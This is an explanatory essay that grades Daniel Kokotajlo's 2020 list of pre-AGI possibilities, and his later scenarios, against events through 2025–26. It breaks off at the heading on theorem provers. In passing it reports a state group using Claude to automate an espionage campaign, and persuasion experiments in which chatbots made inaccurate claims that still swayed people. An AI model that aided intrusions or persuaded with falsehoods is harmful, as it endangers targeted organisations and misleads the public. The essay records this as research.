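# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 list "Relevant pre-AGI possibilities", checked against what happened

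## What was on the list, and how can it be checked?

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020) lists 47 developments that might come before advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) and would matter for AI safety or AI policy if they did. AGI here means AI that can learn and competently perform all the tasks humans do. The entries range from faster chips and better study drugs to a large war and a world government. Kokotajlo published the list on 18 June 2020 on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, where he then worked. He later moved to OpenAI and, after leaving, co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The byline is his alone, but AI Impacts (2020), in its record of the year's work, also credits the post to Asya Bergal, who built the page's interactive button with him.

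Kokotajlo began by complaining that people reasoning about advanced AGI tend to picture it arriving in a world much like today's, even though almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed in important ways by then. He saw two remedies. One is to reason so abstractly that the conclusions hold whatever happens. The other is to list particular changes and check whether the reasoning still holds under them. For instance, a plan to restrain AI projects by controlling the supply of chips looks stronger if chip-making becomes even more concentrated (item 4) and weaker if nanoscale manufacturing becomes cheap and common (item 5). Kokotajlo mostly used the abstract approach, but guessed that a first try at the other might bring easy gains.

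Kokotajlo gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking other people, searching the web, and reading Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and the projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A candidate had to be plausible and probably strategically relevant, meaning likely to make a difference to AI safety or AI policy. He judged both by guesswork, spent little time on any one entry, and kept doubtful cases in. The project had begun as formal research for AI Impacts, but he decided that it was really "a fun speculative brainstorm" and worked better as a blog post.

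### The entries and their codes

The 47 items fall into six categories. The numbers are those that the entries carry in the copies of the post on discussion forums.

| Category | Items | Count | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | 1–8 | 8 | Dramatically improved computing hardware (2); manufacturing consolidation (4) |
| Technical tools | 9–15 | 7 | Prediction tools (9); AI interpretability tools (13) |
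| Human effectiveness | 16–23 | 8 | Deterioration of collective epistemology (16); global catastrophe (23) |
| Attitudes toward AGI | 24–28 | 5 | Shift in level of public attention on AGI (24); AI alignment warning shot (28) |
| Precursors to AGI | 29–36 | 8 | Brain-machine interfaces (31); weak AGI (33) |
| Shifts in the balance of power | 37–47 | 11 | Major leak of AI research (37); large war (45) |

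On the list, interpretability tools are tools for working out an AI system's reasoning, goals and plans. Collective epistemology is how a society notices problems, discusses them and reaches the truth. An alignment warning shot is a convincing real-world case of an AI system failing to pursue what people intended. Weak AGI can do everything humans do, but less well than a skilled human. The list also includes expensive AGI (34) and slow AGI (35). Because all three are kinds of AGI, the list's end point has to be *advanced* AGI, which is better, cheaper or faster than any of them.

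Kokotajlo made the categories after he had the entries, and the entries fit them only loosely. For example, he put global catastrophes, such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, under "human effectiveness".

A full entry defines a development and then describes its consequences. In item 2, the development is that computing hardware improves at least as fast as Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Kokotajlo listed nine ways this might happen, from chips specialised for AI to quantum computing. He then described consequences, for example that any given AI capability would arrive earlier and that the relative importance of hardware and research talent would change. Other entries are much less detailed. Kokotajlo gave global economic collapse (item 21) a single sentence, about slower research and possible war, and did not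 specify how bad an economy must get to count as collapsed.

Letters after each title mark the kind of relevance Kokotajlo had in mind:

- TML, timelines: how long advanced AI takes to develop.
- TAS, technical AI safety: how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, or which research that would take.
- POL, policy: how easily the relevant actors can coordinate to reduce the risks, and which policies matter.
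- CHA, chaos: how chaotic the world is. Kokotajlo counted this because chaos might favour flexible strategies over ones that depend on specific predictions, and might make wars and new ideologies more likely.
- MIS, miscellaneous.

Forty of the 47 items have the policy code and only 23 have the technical safety code, so the list is more useful for planning AI policy than for designing a safe system. Ten items have all five codes. Two items, the harbinger of AGI (27) and the warning shot (28), have the code ALN, which is missing from the key and is probably a leftover label for alignment.

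### Does the world change much before AGI?

A commenter soon questioned the premise, asking why Kokotajlo thought almost everyone expected an importantly different world. The commenter by default expected the world to look much as it did in 2020 in strategically relevant ways, but still thought big changes were worth considering. Kokotajlo conceded that he might have been overconfident because he had generalised from the people he had talked to. He added that his bar for strategic relevance was fairly low, as the entries would show.

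That second remark makes the disagreement somewhat less serious, because two people could agree on every event between 2020 and AGI and still differ on whether the world had changed "importantly". One might count a new national centre of AI research, while the other might count only something on the scale of a world war.

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, returned to the question in 2025. Its article *The first type of transformative AI?* argues that the order in which AI changes the world should guide what people do now, because early changes affect who holds power, what people think of AI and which tools they have, which in turn shape later changes. Lizka, who co-wrote the article, said in a forum post that most preparation for advanced AI could be close to worthless if the assumption of a "normal" world turns out wrong.

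The article compares three paths. On the first, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress, and AGI arrives among institutions much like the present ones. In that case, preparing to automate safety research looks especially important. On the second, AI agents speed up the whole economy first. Many people lose their jobs, governments may struggle to keep up, and plans that need serious political will become more realistic. On the third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, which may make large-scale coordination feasible or leave many people misled by their own assistants.

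Forethought grants that planning around the silent path could make sense, because progress might be too fast for other technologies to spread, and safety work might matter more if hardly anyone else is paying attention. But the article also points out that technology rarely advances in large jumps and that existing AI systems already seem close to the transformative kind. A note in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, adds that about a billion people were using chatbots at least weekly some three years after ChatGPT's launch. This is good evidence of fast adoption but weaker evidence that the strategic landscape has changed, because a billion people can use a product without any shift in who controls AI or how safely they build it. The article concludes that focusing on the silent path isn't clearly wrong, but that this path may get too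 much attention because it is the easiest to picture.

Forethought's candidates overlap a good deal with Kokotajlo's entries, including resource gluts, better foresight, new ways to coordinate and shifts of power between companies and states. But all of Forethought's candidates are effects of AI, while Kokotajlo also listed earthquakes, wars and economic collapse, which can upset a plan for AGI even if AI didn't cause them. He did not put his entries in order of arrival.

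### The "Generate Future" button

Kokotajlo and Bergal's button turned the list into a crude simulator. In its default form it works like this:

1. Each item has a box, which starts at 0.
2. The user fills the box with a probability between 0 and 1 that the item will occur, in a strategically relevant way, before advanced AI.
3. The user clicks the button, and the program draws a random future, a set of items that come true, according to those probabilities.

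A user who entered 0.2 in all 47 boxes would get an average of nine or ten of the developments in each future. Kokotajlo found the button useful because the futures it gave him looked too crazy, and he concluded that his probabilities were probably too high across the board. He also distrusted the usual way of imagining the future, in which a writer picks a striking feature, such as a slow takeoff, and then invents a past to justify it. He thought people were bad at simulating randomness in their heads, so he had a program do it.

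Kokotajlo acknowledged that the button ignores correlations. Suppose a user gives improved hardware (2) a probability of 0.6 and stagnating hardware (3) a probability of 0.3. The two exclude each other, but independent draws produce both in 18% of futures (0.6 × 0.3). He advised redoing any future that seemed silly, or choosing between contradictory items by tossing a coin or looking at what else had come up.

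A second way of using the button mostly avoids the problem. The user enters probabilities for the next five years only, clicks, and treats the result as what happened. The user then revises every probability for the following five years to reflect that result, and clicks again. The revisions can account for correlations between periods, such as a war raising the chance of economic collapse in the next five years, but two contradictory items can still turn up within the same period. Kokotajlo wrote one detailed future this way, beginning with 2020 to 2025, and used a random number generator to decide whether AGI arrived in each year.

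The page had pre-set values for users who didn't want to fill in 47 boxes. Kokotajlo spent a few seconds on each value, called them "non-expert, hasty guesses" and asked readers not to take them seriously. Grading him on them would be unfair. It would also be uninformative, because he thought the criteria for judging whether an item had come true were ambiguous.

### Why hits are not forecasting successes

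A count of how many of the 47 items came true can't serve as a score, because the items have no dates or thresholds. The only deadline is the arrival of advanced AGI, so an item that hasn't happened yet may still happen before then. Readers also have to decide for themselves when prediction tools are "dramatically better" or a glut is "massive".

Six of the items form three opposed pairs. One item in each pair is likely to come true whatever happens, so these six would almost automatically produce three hits and three misses. Hardware either keeps up with Moore's law (2) or falls well behind it (3), with little room for an outcome in between. When the software for AGI arrives, there may be plenty of hardware ready to run it (7, hardware overhang), or researchers may know how to build AGI before the hardware exists (8, hardware underhang). Spying may become more effective relative to the defences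 against it (38) or less effective (39).

Four more items would come true with a change in either direction. Public attention to AGI may rise or fall (24). Investors and governments may rush toward AGI or away from it (25). Governments may become more or less important in AI development, or some third kind of actor may become more important (42). A new national centre of AI research may emerge, or the United States or China may drop out (44). These items would be false only if conditions stayed stable, which was always unlikely over several years in a field moving as fast as AI.

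Some developments had also begun before Kokotajlo published. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text), so narrow AI for natural language processing (12) was already well under way. Item 23 lists "global pandemic" as an example of a possible catastrophe. GBH (2020) reported World Health Organization figures showing 150,000 new confirmed COVID-19 cases on the day the list appeared, the highest one-day total until then.

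Misses are also hard to interpret. Kokotajlo deliberately kept entries he thought doubtful, and a brainstorm of remote possibilities would have been too timid if everything in it had come true. His later forecast is easier to check. In the Asterisk interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he goes through that forecast, which he had laid out year by year. The 2023 section includes a prediction about AI revenue that a reader can mark right or wrong.

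Each item on the list can be judged on its own wording by asking whether it occurred and whether it mattered for AI in the way the entry described. The second question follows Kokotajlo's instruction for the button, which was to estimate the chance of an item occurring "in a strategically relevant way". The pandemic clearly occurred, but its relevance is harder to judge. His entry suggested that a catastrophe might cause conflict and slow down research, and case counts can't show whether COVID-19 did either. Because his bar for relevance was low, the test requires a particular effect that he named, rather than a vague sense that the event was important.

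Each item then gets one of four verdicts, as of 31 December 2025:

- **Happened:** the development occurred and had an effect on AI of the kind described.
- **Happened in part:** it occurred in a weaker form than the entry describes, or occurred in full without the effect on AI.
- **Did not happen:** it had not occurred by that date, though it still might before advanced AGI.
- **Cannot be judged:** the wording is too loose, or the evidence is out of public reach, as it often is with espionage.

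The list's wording changed once. On the AI Impacts site, the entry on medicine to boost mental abilities (18) also has a passage on better education and tutoring software, with a link that Kokotajlo opened on 9 July 2020, three weeks after publication. The forum copies lack this passage, so item 18 is easier to satisfy in the AI Impacts version.

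## How did the one dated scenario made from the list turn out?

An unsigned, undated document matches Kokotajlo's description of the future he wrote using the button and linked from his post. Its writer rolled dice to decide when AGI would arrive. The program drew six items for 2020 to 2025. The table also covers items 3 and 38, which contradict two of the six.

| Item | In the scenario? | Verdict, end of 2025 |
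|---|---|---|
| Dramatically improved computing hardware (2) | Yes | Happened in part |
| Stagnation in computing hardware progress (3) | No | Did not happen |
| Prediction tools (9) | Yes | Happened in part |
| Credible commitment mechanisms (14) | Yes | Did not happen |
| Deterioration of collective epistemology (16) | Yes | Cannot be judged |
| Automation of human labor (36) | Yes | Happened in part |
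| Shift in favor of espionage (38) | No | Cannot be judged |
| Shift in favor of counterespionage (39) | Yes | Cannot be judged |

The program picked the items at random, so the scenario was not Kokotajlo's central forecast. An item with a five-year probability of 0.1 comes up in one draw out of ten, and the document doesn't include the probabilities he entered. One poor match is therefore weak evidence about his calibration, meaning whether events he considers 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. The scenario's details are better evidence of how he pictured the items, because the program supplied only titles such as "Automation of human labor" and he had to work out who would automate what, and how fast.

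### Robotaxis and jobs (36)

In the scenario, Tesla finishes its self-driving software in 2021 and gets legal approval to run robotaxis by 2023. By 2025, competitors have caught up and about ten million Americans have lost jobs driving taxis, trucks and buses. Other industries, perhaps call centres and retail, are cutting jobs too.

Tesla was much slower than that. It began supervised robotaxi rides only in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In December 2025 the company started testing cars with nobody inside, but InsideEVs reported that paying passengers in Austin, Texas, still rode with a human supervisor. Tesla offered its first rides without a supervisor on 22 January 2026, and only in "a few" of its cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).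 By December 2026 it had more than 1,300 robotaxis, mostly in Texas and Florida, where Kothari says the rules are looser.

Waymo, which the scenario doesn't mention, put driverless taxis into wide use. It is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before, and over 400,000 a week across six US metropolitan areas by February 2026. By September it was operating in 14 cities, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). The scenario was right that Americans would be taking commercial robotaxis by 2025, but it had the wrong company in the lead and greatly exaggerated the effect on jobs.

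If a full-time taxi driver completes 100 rides a week, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would replace the work of about 4,000 drivers, or one for every 2,500 replaced in the scenario. The 100 is a rough assumption, but the scenario would still be a large exaggeration if the true figure were a third or three times as large.

Waymo had not removed all the labour or waste either. In the third quarter of 2026, its remote staff had to help a stopped car about four times per 100 rides, and its cars drove 47.9% of their miles with no rider aboard, according to state regulator figures in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Demand was still growing, though. Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

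Official job figures rule out ten million displaced drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* lists 7.3 million unemployed Americans across all occupations. That figure alone isn't conclusive, because displaced drivers might have found other work. But the entire transport and warehousing sector employed only 6.6 million people in May 2026, and its unemployment rate was 3.6%, according to the bureau. Many drivers work in other sectors or for themselves, but a loss on the scenario's scale would still be obvious.

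The sector did lose 104,000 jobs between December 2024 and December 2025, as Kingston reported in *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs*. That is under 2% of the sector's jobs. Trucking and warehousing were among the areas that lost jobs. Robotaxis carry passengers, so they can't explain those losses.

Language models are a more likely source of job losses than self-driving cars, and economists disagree about how many losses they had caused by 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They compared occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed,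 even after they accounted for shocks that hit whole firms. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a much less alarming conclusion in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

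These results can both be right. A firm that keeps its staff but stops hiring beginners would barely change the average pay and hours of existing workers, but would still hurt young people looking for work. The American result is also more open to other explanations, because technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The automation in Kokotajlo's entry therefore happened in part. There was plausibly some entry-level displacement by 2025, but not the social upheaval or dramatic growth the entry describes.

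### Computer chips (2 and 3)

Kokotajlo set a fairly clear test for item 2. Hardware must improve at least as fast as Moore's law. If performance doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 2^(5.5/2), or about 6.7, over the five and a half years from June 2020 to December 2025. The scenario is bolder, with several new chip designs making the cost of computing for AI "fall off a cliff" and progress slightly faster than Moore's law.

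The research group Epoch AI has the most useful long-run data. In its *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos estimated that the performance per dollar of the graphics chips used for machine learning doubled every 2.1 years. At that pace it would grow about 6.1-fold in five and a half years, just short of the test. Their data stop in 2023, so the last two years are extrapolated.

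The evidence from individual chips is mixed. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers around the start of 2025, does roughly seven times as many 16-bit calculations per second as its A100 from 2020. The newer chip costs a good deal more, partly because Nvidia kept some of the gain as profit, so performance per dollar improved less. But newer chips can also calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, which is much faster and often accurate enough for AI. This speedup should count, because Kokotajlo listed specialisation for AI as one route to better hardware.

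Hardware progress was somewhat slower or somewhat faster than Moore's law, depending on which of these measures you use. "Happened in part" seems fair for item 2. Item 3 requires progress substantially slower than Moore's law, and the evidence doesn't support that.

The cost of getting an answer of a given quality from a language model fell far faster than the cost of chips, largely because developers learned to get the same performance from smaller models and ran them more efficiently. Those are software improvements, so counting them toward item 2 would greatly overstate how much chips improved.

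### Forecasting tools (9)

The scenario's prediction tools are swarms of AI forecasters that compete in something like a market. They start to transform politics, war and project management. Big companies make employees take part in internal prediction markets, partly to produce data for the algorithms.

General language models that can forecast reasonably well arrived instead. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts by models and people about events that haven't happened yet, so that nobody can look up the answer. It uses a form of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The models had already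 outperformed the general public.

Prediction markets also grew from a hobby into a business. In October 2025 Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets. This growth doesn't show that the markets became more accurate, and much of the new money was bet on sports. Kokotajlo asked for tools "dramatically better" at predicting some important aspect of the world. By the end of 2025 people could get cheap forecasts on almost any subject that were nearly as good as those of the best humans. That is a real change, but a weaker one than he described.

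### Spies and defenders (38 and 39)

In the scenario, the defenders win. Forecasting AIs learn what normal network traffic looks like, so they can spot intruders very easily.

Many publicly known intrusions were not detected in time. In late 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. A year later Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to automate most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Kokotajlo evidently doesn't think the defenders have won either. When 80,000 Hours asked him whether China could steal a leading US company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, he answered "Quite plausible" and added that this type of industrial espionage happens all the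 time.

There was progress in defence too. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first three finished standards for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. A year later, in the final of a DARPA contest, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. But attackers can use the same ability to break into programs if they find the flaws first, and organisations often take months to install repairs.

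All this contradicts the scenario's easy victory for defenders, but it isn't enough to judge items 38 and 39, which concern the *relative* effectiveness of the two sides. Judging them would require knowing how many attempts fail and how many succeed undetected, and intelligence agencies don't publish either number.

### Smart contracts (14)

The scenario's commitment mechanism is the blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. For agreements that a government might not enforce, companies use "smart contracts", which are programs stored on a blockchain that carry out a deal automatically.

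People did use smart contracts heavily between 2020 and 2025, but mostly to trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrency. They spread so little beyond finance because a program can check only what is recorded on the blockchain. It can release one payment when another arrives, but it can't check whether a company tried hard to meet a goal, Kokotajlo's own example of a promise that courts can't enforce, or whether a laboratory really stopped training a model. Somebody has to report such facts to the program, and the parties must trust that person. The entry describes a significant expansion in the commitments that relevant actors can make, and this did not happen.

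### News and public debate (16)

In the scenario's version of item 16, traditional news organisations go bankrupt or turn to clickbait, and most Americans get their news from social sites full of propaganda. This distorts what officials and academics spend their time on.

Part of this resembles what happened. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 54% of Americans had got news from social media or video platforms in the previous week, compared with 50% from television. Gallup found in 2025 that 28% of Americans trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount, down from 40% in 2020.

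But people can have low trust without holding false beliefs. Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed the research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who already want it. They also warned against blaming social media for broad social problems without good evidence that it causes them.

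In the Asterisk interview, Kokotajlo said that AI propaganda had been less common than he feared, but that he had "huge error bars" on its effect because the people who run bot farms don't publish papers about it. More fundamentally, there is no agreed measure of how well a society notices problems and reaches the truth, and the surveys measure only related things. So item 16 can't be judged, although the decline in trust makes it more likely than not that this ability has deteriorated somewhat in the United States.

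### The second instalment

For 2025 to 2030, the scenario describes a strong movement to ban or restrict AI, mainly in reaction to job losses, and then AGI in 2029, a date set by rolling dice. Opposition to AI has grown, but the event that starts the movement in the scenario, ten million drivers losing their jobs, has not happened. The AGI date can't be checked yet.

### The scenario he reasoned out

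In June 2021 Kokotajlo and Katja Grace of AI Impacts organised a two-day online workshop on writing futures of this kind. The invitation, AI Impacts' *Vignettes Workshop* (2021), asked people to write a plausible history of the future, criticise the implausible parts of each other's, and revise. It also pointed them to the random generator. Kokotajlo did not use the generator for his own contribution, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote what he thought would happen in 2022, took that as given, wrote 2023, and continued to 2026. He said the result was as realistic as he could make it, but he fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly.

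The two scenarios differ in subject as well as method. The 2020 draw left out item 12, narrow AI for natural language processing, so the first scenario has no chatbots. In the second, which is mostly about them, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, the hype is enormous in 2023, and by 2025 the focus has shifted from bigger models to ones that work for longer before answering.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) contains an outside check of 35 claims for the first three years:

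| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Claims checked | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The grader's printed totals of 8 partly correct and 6 wrong don't match the yearly figures, so the last column here is the sum of the three years. The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% in 2022 to 44% in 2024. A decline is expected, since each year builds on guesses about the year before.

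The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some claims, such as "The hype is building", are hard to get wrong. Others were much riskier, including Kokotajlo's prediction that the largest training run up to 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 calculations, which the grader counted among the most impressive claims. The worst misses were the predictions that hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. In general, the technical claims did better than the social ones.

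The dice don't explain every failure of the first scenario, because Kokotajlo repeated one of them when he was choosing freely. In his 2021 scenario he again expected a flood of online propaganda, this time produced by AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists this among the few things that scenario got wrong. He reversed his prediction about self-driving cars. The 2023 chapter says they don't seem to be coming "anytime soon", and he cited this in the Asterisk interview as evidence that he doesn't overestimate change in the physical world. Waymo's 15 million rides in 2025 suggest he underestimated it in this case.

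His next scenario, *AI 2027*, contains many more numbers. He and his colleagues graded its first year themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They grouped the 15 quantitative predictions by category before averaging, because seven were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

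The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The lead among the top US companies was zero to two months, shorter than the predicted three to nine.

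*AI 2027* describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. The AI Futures Project calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, it moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

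## Which of the other technologies arrived?

Twenty more items describe technologies. By the end of 2025, three had arrived, five had partly arrived and ten had not. The other two can't be judged until AGI arrives.

| Item | Verdict, end of 2025 | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced science automation and research tools (1) | Happened | AI predicts protein structures that used to take months or years of laboratory work |
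| Manufacturing consolidation (4) | Happened | One Taiwanese company makes most advanced chips, and the US restricts exports |
| Advanced additive manufacturing (5) | Did not happen | 3D printing remained a specialist method, and nobody built a nanofactory |
| Massive resource glut (6) | Did not happen | Solar panels became much cheaper, but energy and raw materials in general did not |
| Hardware overhang (7) | Cannot be judged | Depends on the hardware available when AGI software arrives |
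| Hardware underhang (8) | Cannot be judged | Depends on the hardware available when AGI software arrives |
| Persuasion tools (10) | Happened in part | Chatbots change opinions in experiments, mostly by supplying claims |
| Theorem provers (11) | Happened in part | AI writes machine-checked proofs, with little benefit to alignment research |
| Narrow AI for natural language processing (12) | Happened | Language models understand text and write code |
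| AI interpretability tools (13) | Happened in part | Researchers can trace some of a model's plans, but not reliably |
| Better coordination tools (15) | Happened in part | Crowd-written fact-checks spread on social media, with no clear effect on AI |
| Medicine to boost human mental abilities (18) | Did not happen | No new drug noticeably sped up research |
| Genetic engineering, human cloning, iterated embryo selection (19) | Did not happen | Companies sell embryo screening for predicted intelligence, but there are no enhanced adults |
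| Brain scanning (29) | Did not happen | The most detailed human scan covers about a cubic millimetre |
| Good low-level understanding of the brain (30) | Did not happen | Nobody can accurately simulate even a worm's nervous system |
| Brain-machine interfaces (31) | Happened in part | Implants let dozens of paralysed people control computers |
| In vitro brains (32) | Did not happen | Neurons in a dish learned a simple video game, but no important task |
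| Weak AGI (33) | Did not happen | AI couldn't learn and do all the tasks humans do |
| Expensive AGI (34) | Did not happen | No AGI of any price existed |
| Slow AGI (35) | Did not happen | No AGI of any speed existed |

### Persuasion tools (10)

Kokotajlo described tools that steer people's opinions more reliably than existing methods and are less vulnerable to the target's reasoning and evidence.

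Language models can change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with 19 models, across 707 issues. A conversation moved people's views by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move views by 15.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

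Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies the researchers tried. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the models became less accurate when they used more information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. They may be a by-product of making so many claims.

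Even expert human persuaders couldn't match this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Its experiments on attitudes covered 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did.

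Speed explains much of the gap. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

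Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it was among the best for changing attitudes. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause.

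"Happened in part" fits because the tools persuade well but still work largely through argument, which may not fully match Kokotajlo's description. Someone who changes their mind after hearing new facts is using their reasoning, so you could say that AI just argues very quickly and draws on wide knowledge. But in the comparison with experts, people's reasoning gave them little protection. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which partners had made things up. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

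Kokotajlo feared four uses or effects: groups recruiting spies, governments controlling their populations, corporations controlling their employees, and a breakdown of collective epistemology. Nobody has publicly documented large-scale cases of the first three, and the evidence on the fourth is unclear. The known uses are milder. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes US campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to change their minds. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that foreign governments were using AI to plan propaganda, but it was unclear whether they had used those tactics against the midterms. The experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot for several minutes, whereas voters can ignore a campaign's texts.

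In his November 2020 essay *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo expected progress in these tools to be "gradual and slow", defences to improve, and collective epistemology to get worse but not massively so. He thought chatbots "might become actually good". Within six years they were beating champion debaters, which is hard to call slow. His expectation of limited harm has held up better so far. He also imagined tools that would learn from millions of conversations which sequence of arguments worked on a particular demographic group, but personalisation has mattered much less than he expected.

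### Language and code (12)

Item 12 is narrow AI that understands human language well, including concepts such as "moral" and "honest". Language models do this, and developers use the ability for safety. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), for instance, a model compares answers against written principles, and its judgements help train another model. The main difference from the entry is that these systems are much more general than "narrow AI" suggests.

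Kokotajlo added that software for autocompleting code could multiply programmers' productivity. GitHub released a preview of such a tool, Copilot, in June 2021. In the first well-known trial, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Larger field experiments found a smaller gain. Among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and elsewhere, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026).

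A later trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found instead that AI slowed developers down. It randomly allowed or banned AI for each task as 16 developers worked on their own established projects. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

METR (2026), the research group behind that trial, ran another from August 2025. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

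Different kinds of work explain some of the disagreement. AI can more easily speed up writing a small program from scratch than changing a large, old one that the developer already knows well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern inside one software company, with gains that were large in new projects and barely visible in old ones.

That company set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed, and it approached the target in April 2026. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then grew with experience to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes, and automated tools took over much of the checking. The company was unusually keen on AI and gave its staff unlimited access, so most firms would probably gain less.

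Programmers' own estimates are higher. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, perhaps because AI encourages people to do easy tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Even that may be too high, since developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

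By 2026 AI was writing most new code at some companies. At Google the share was 75%, according to its chief executive, quoted in *Vibe Coding* (2026). Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but slow code review kept some of that gain from reaching the finished product. Autocompletion and its successors clearly raised productivity, and in one favourable case roughly doubled a crude measure of it, but the evidence doesn't yet show a larger multiple across the industry.

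### Theorem provers (11)

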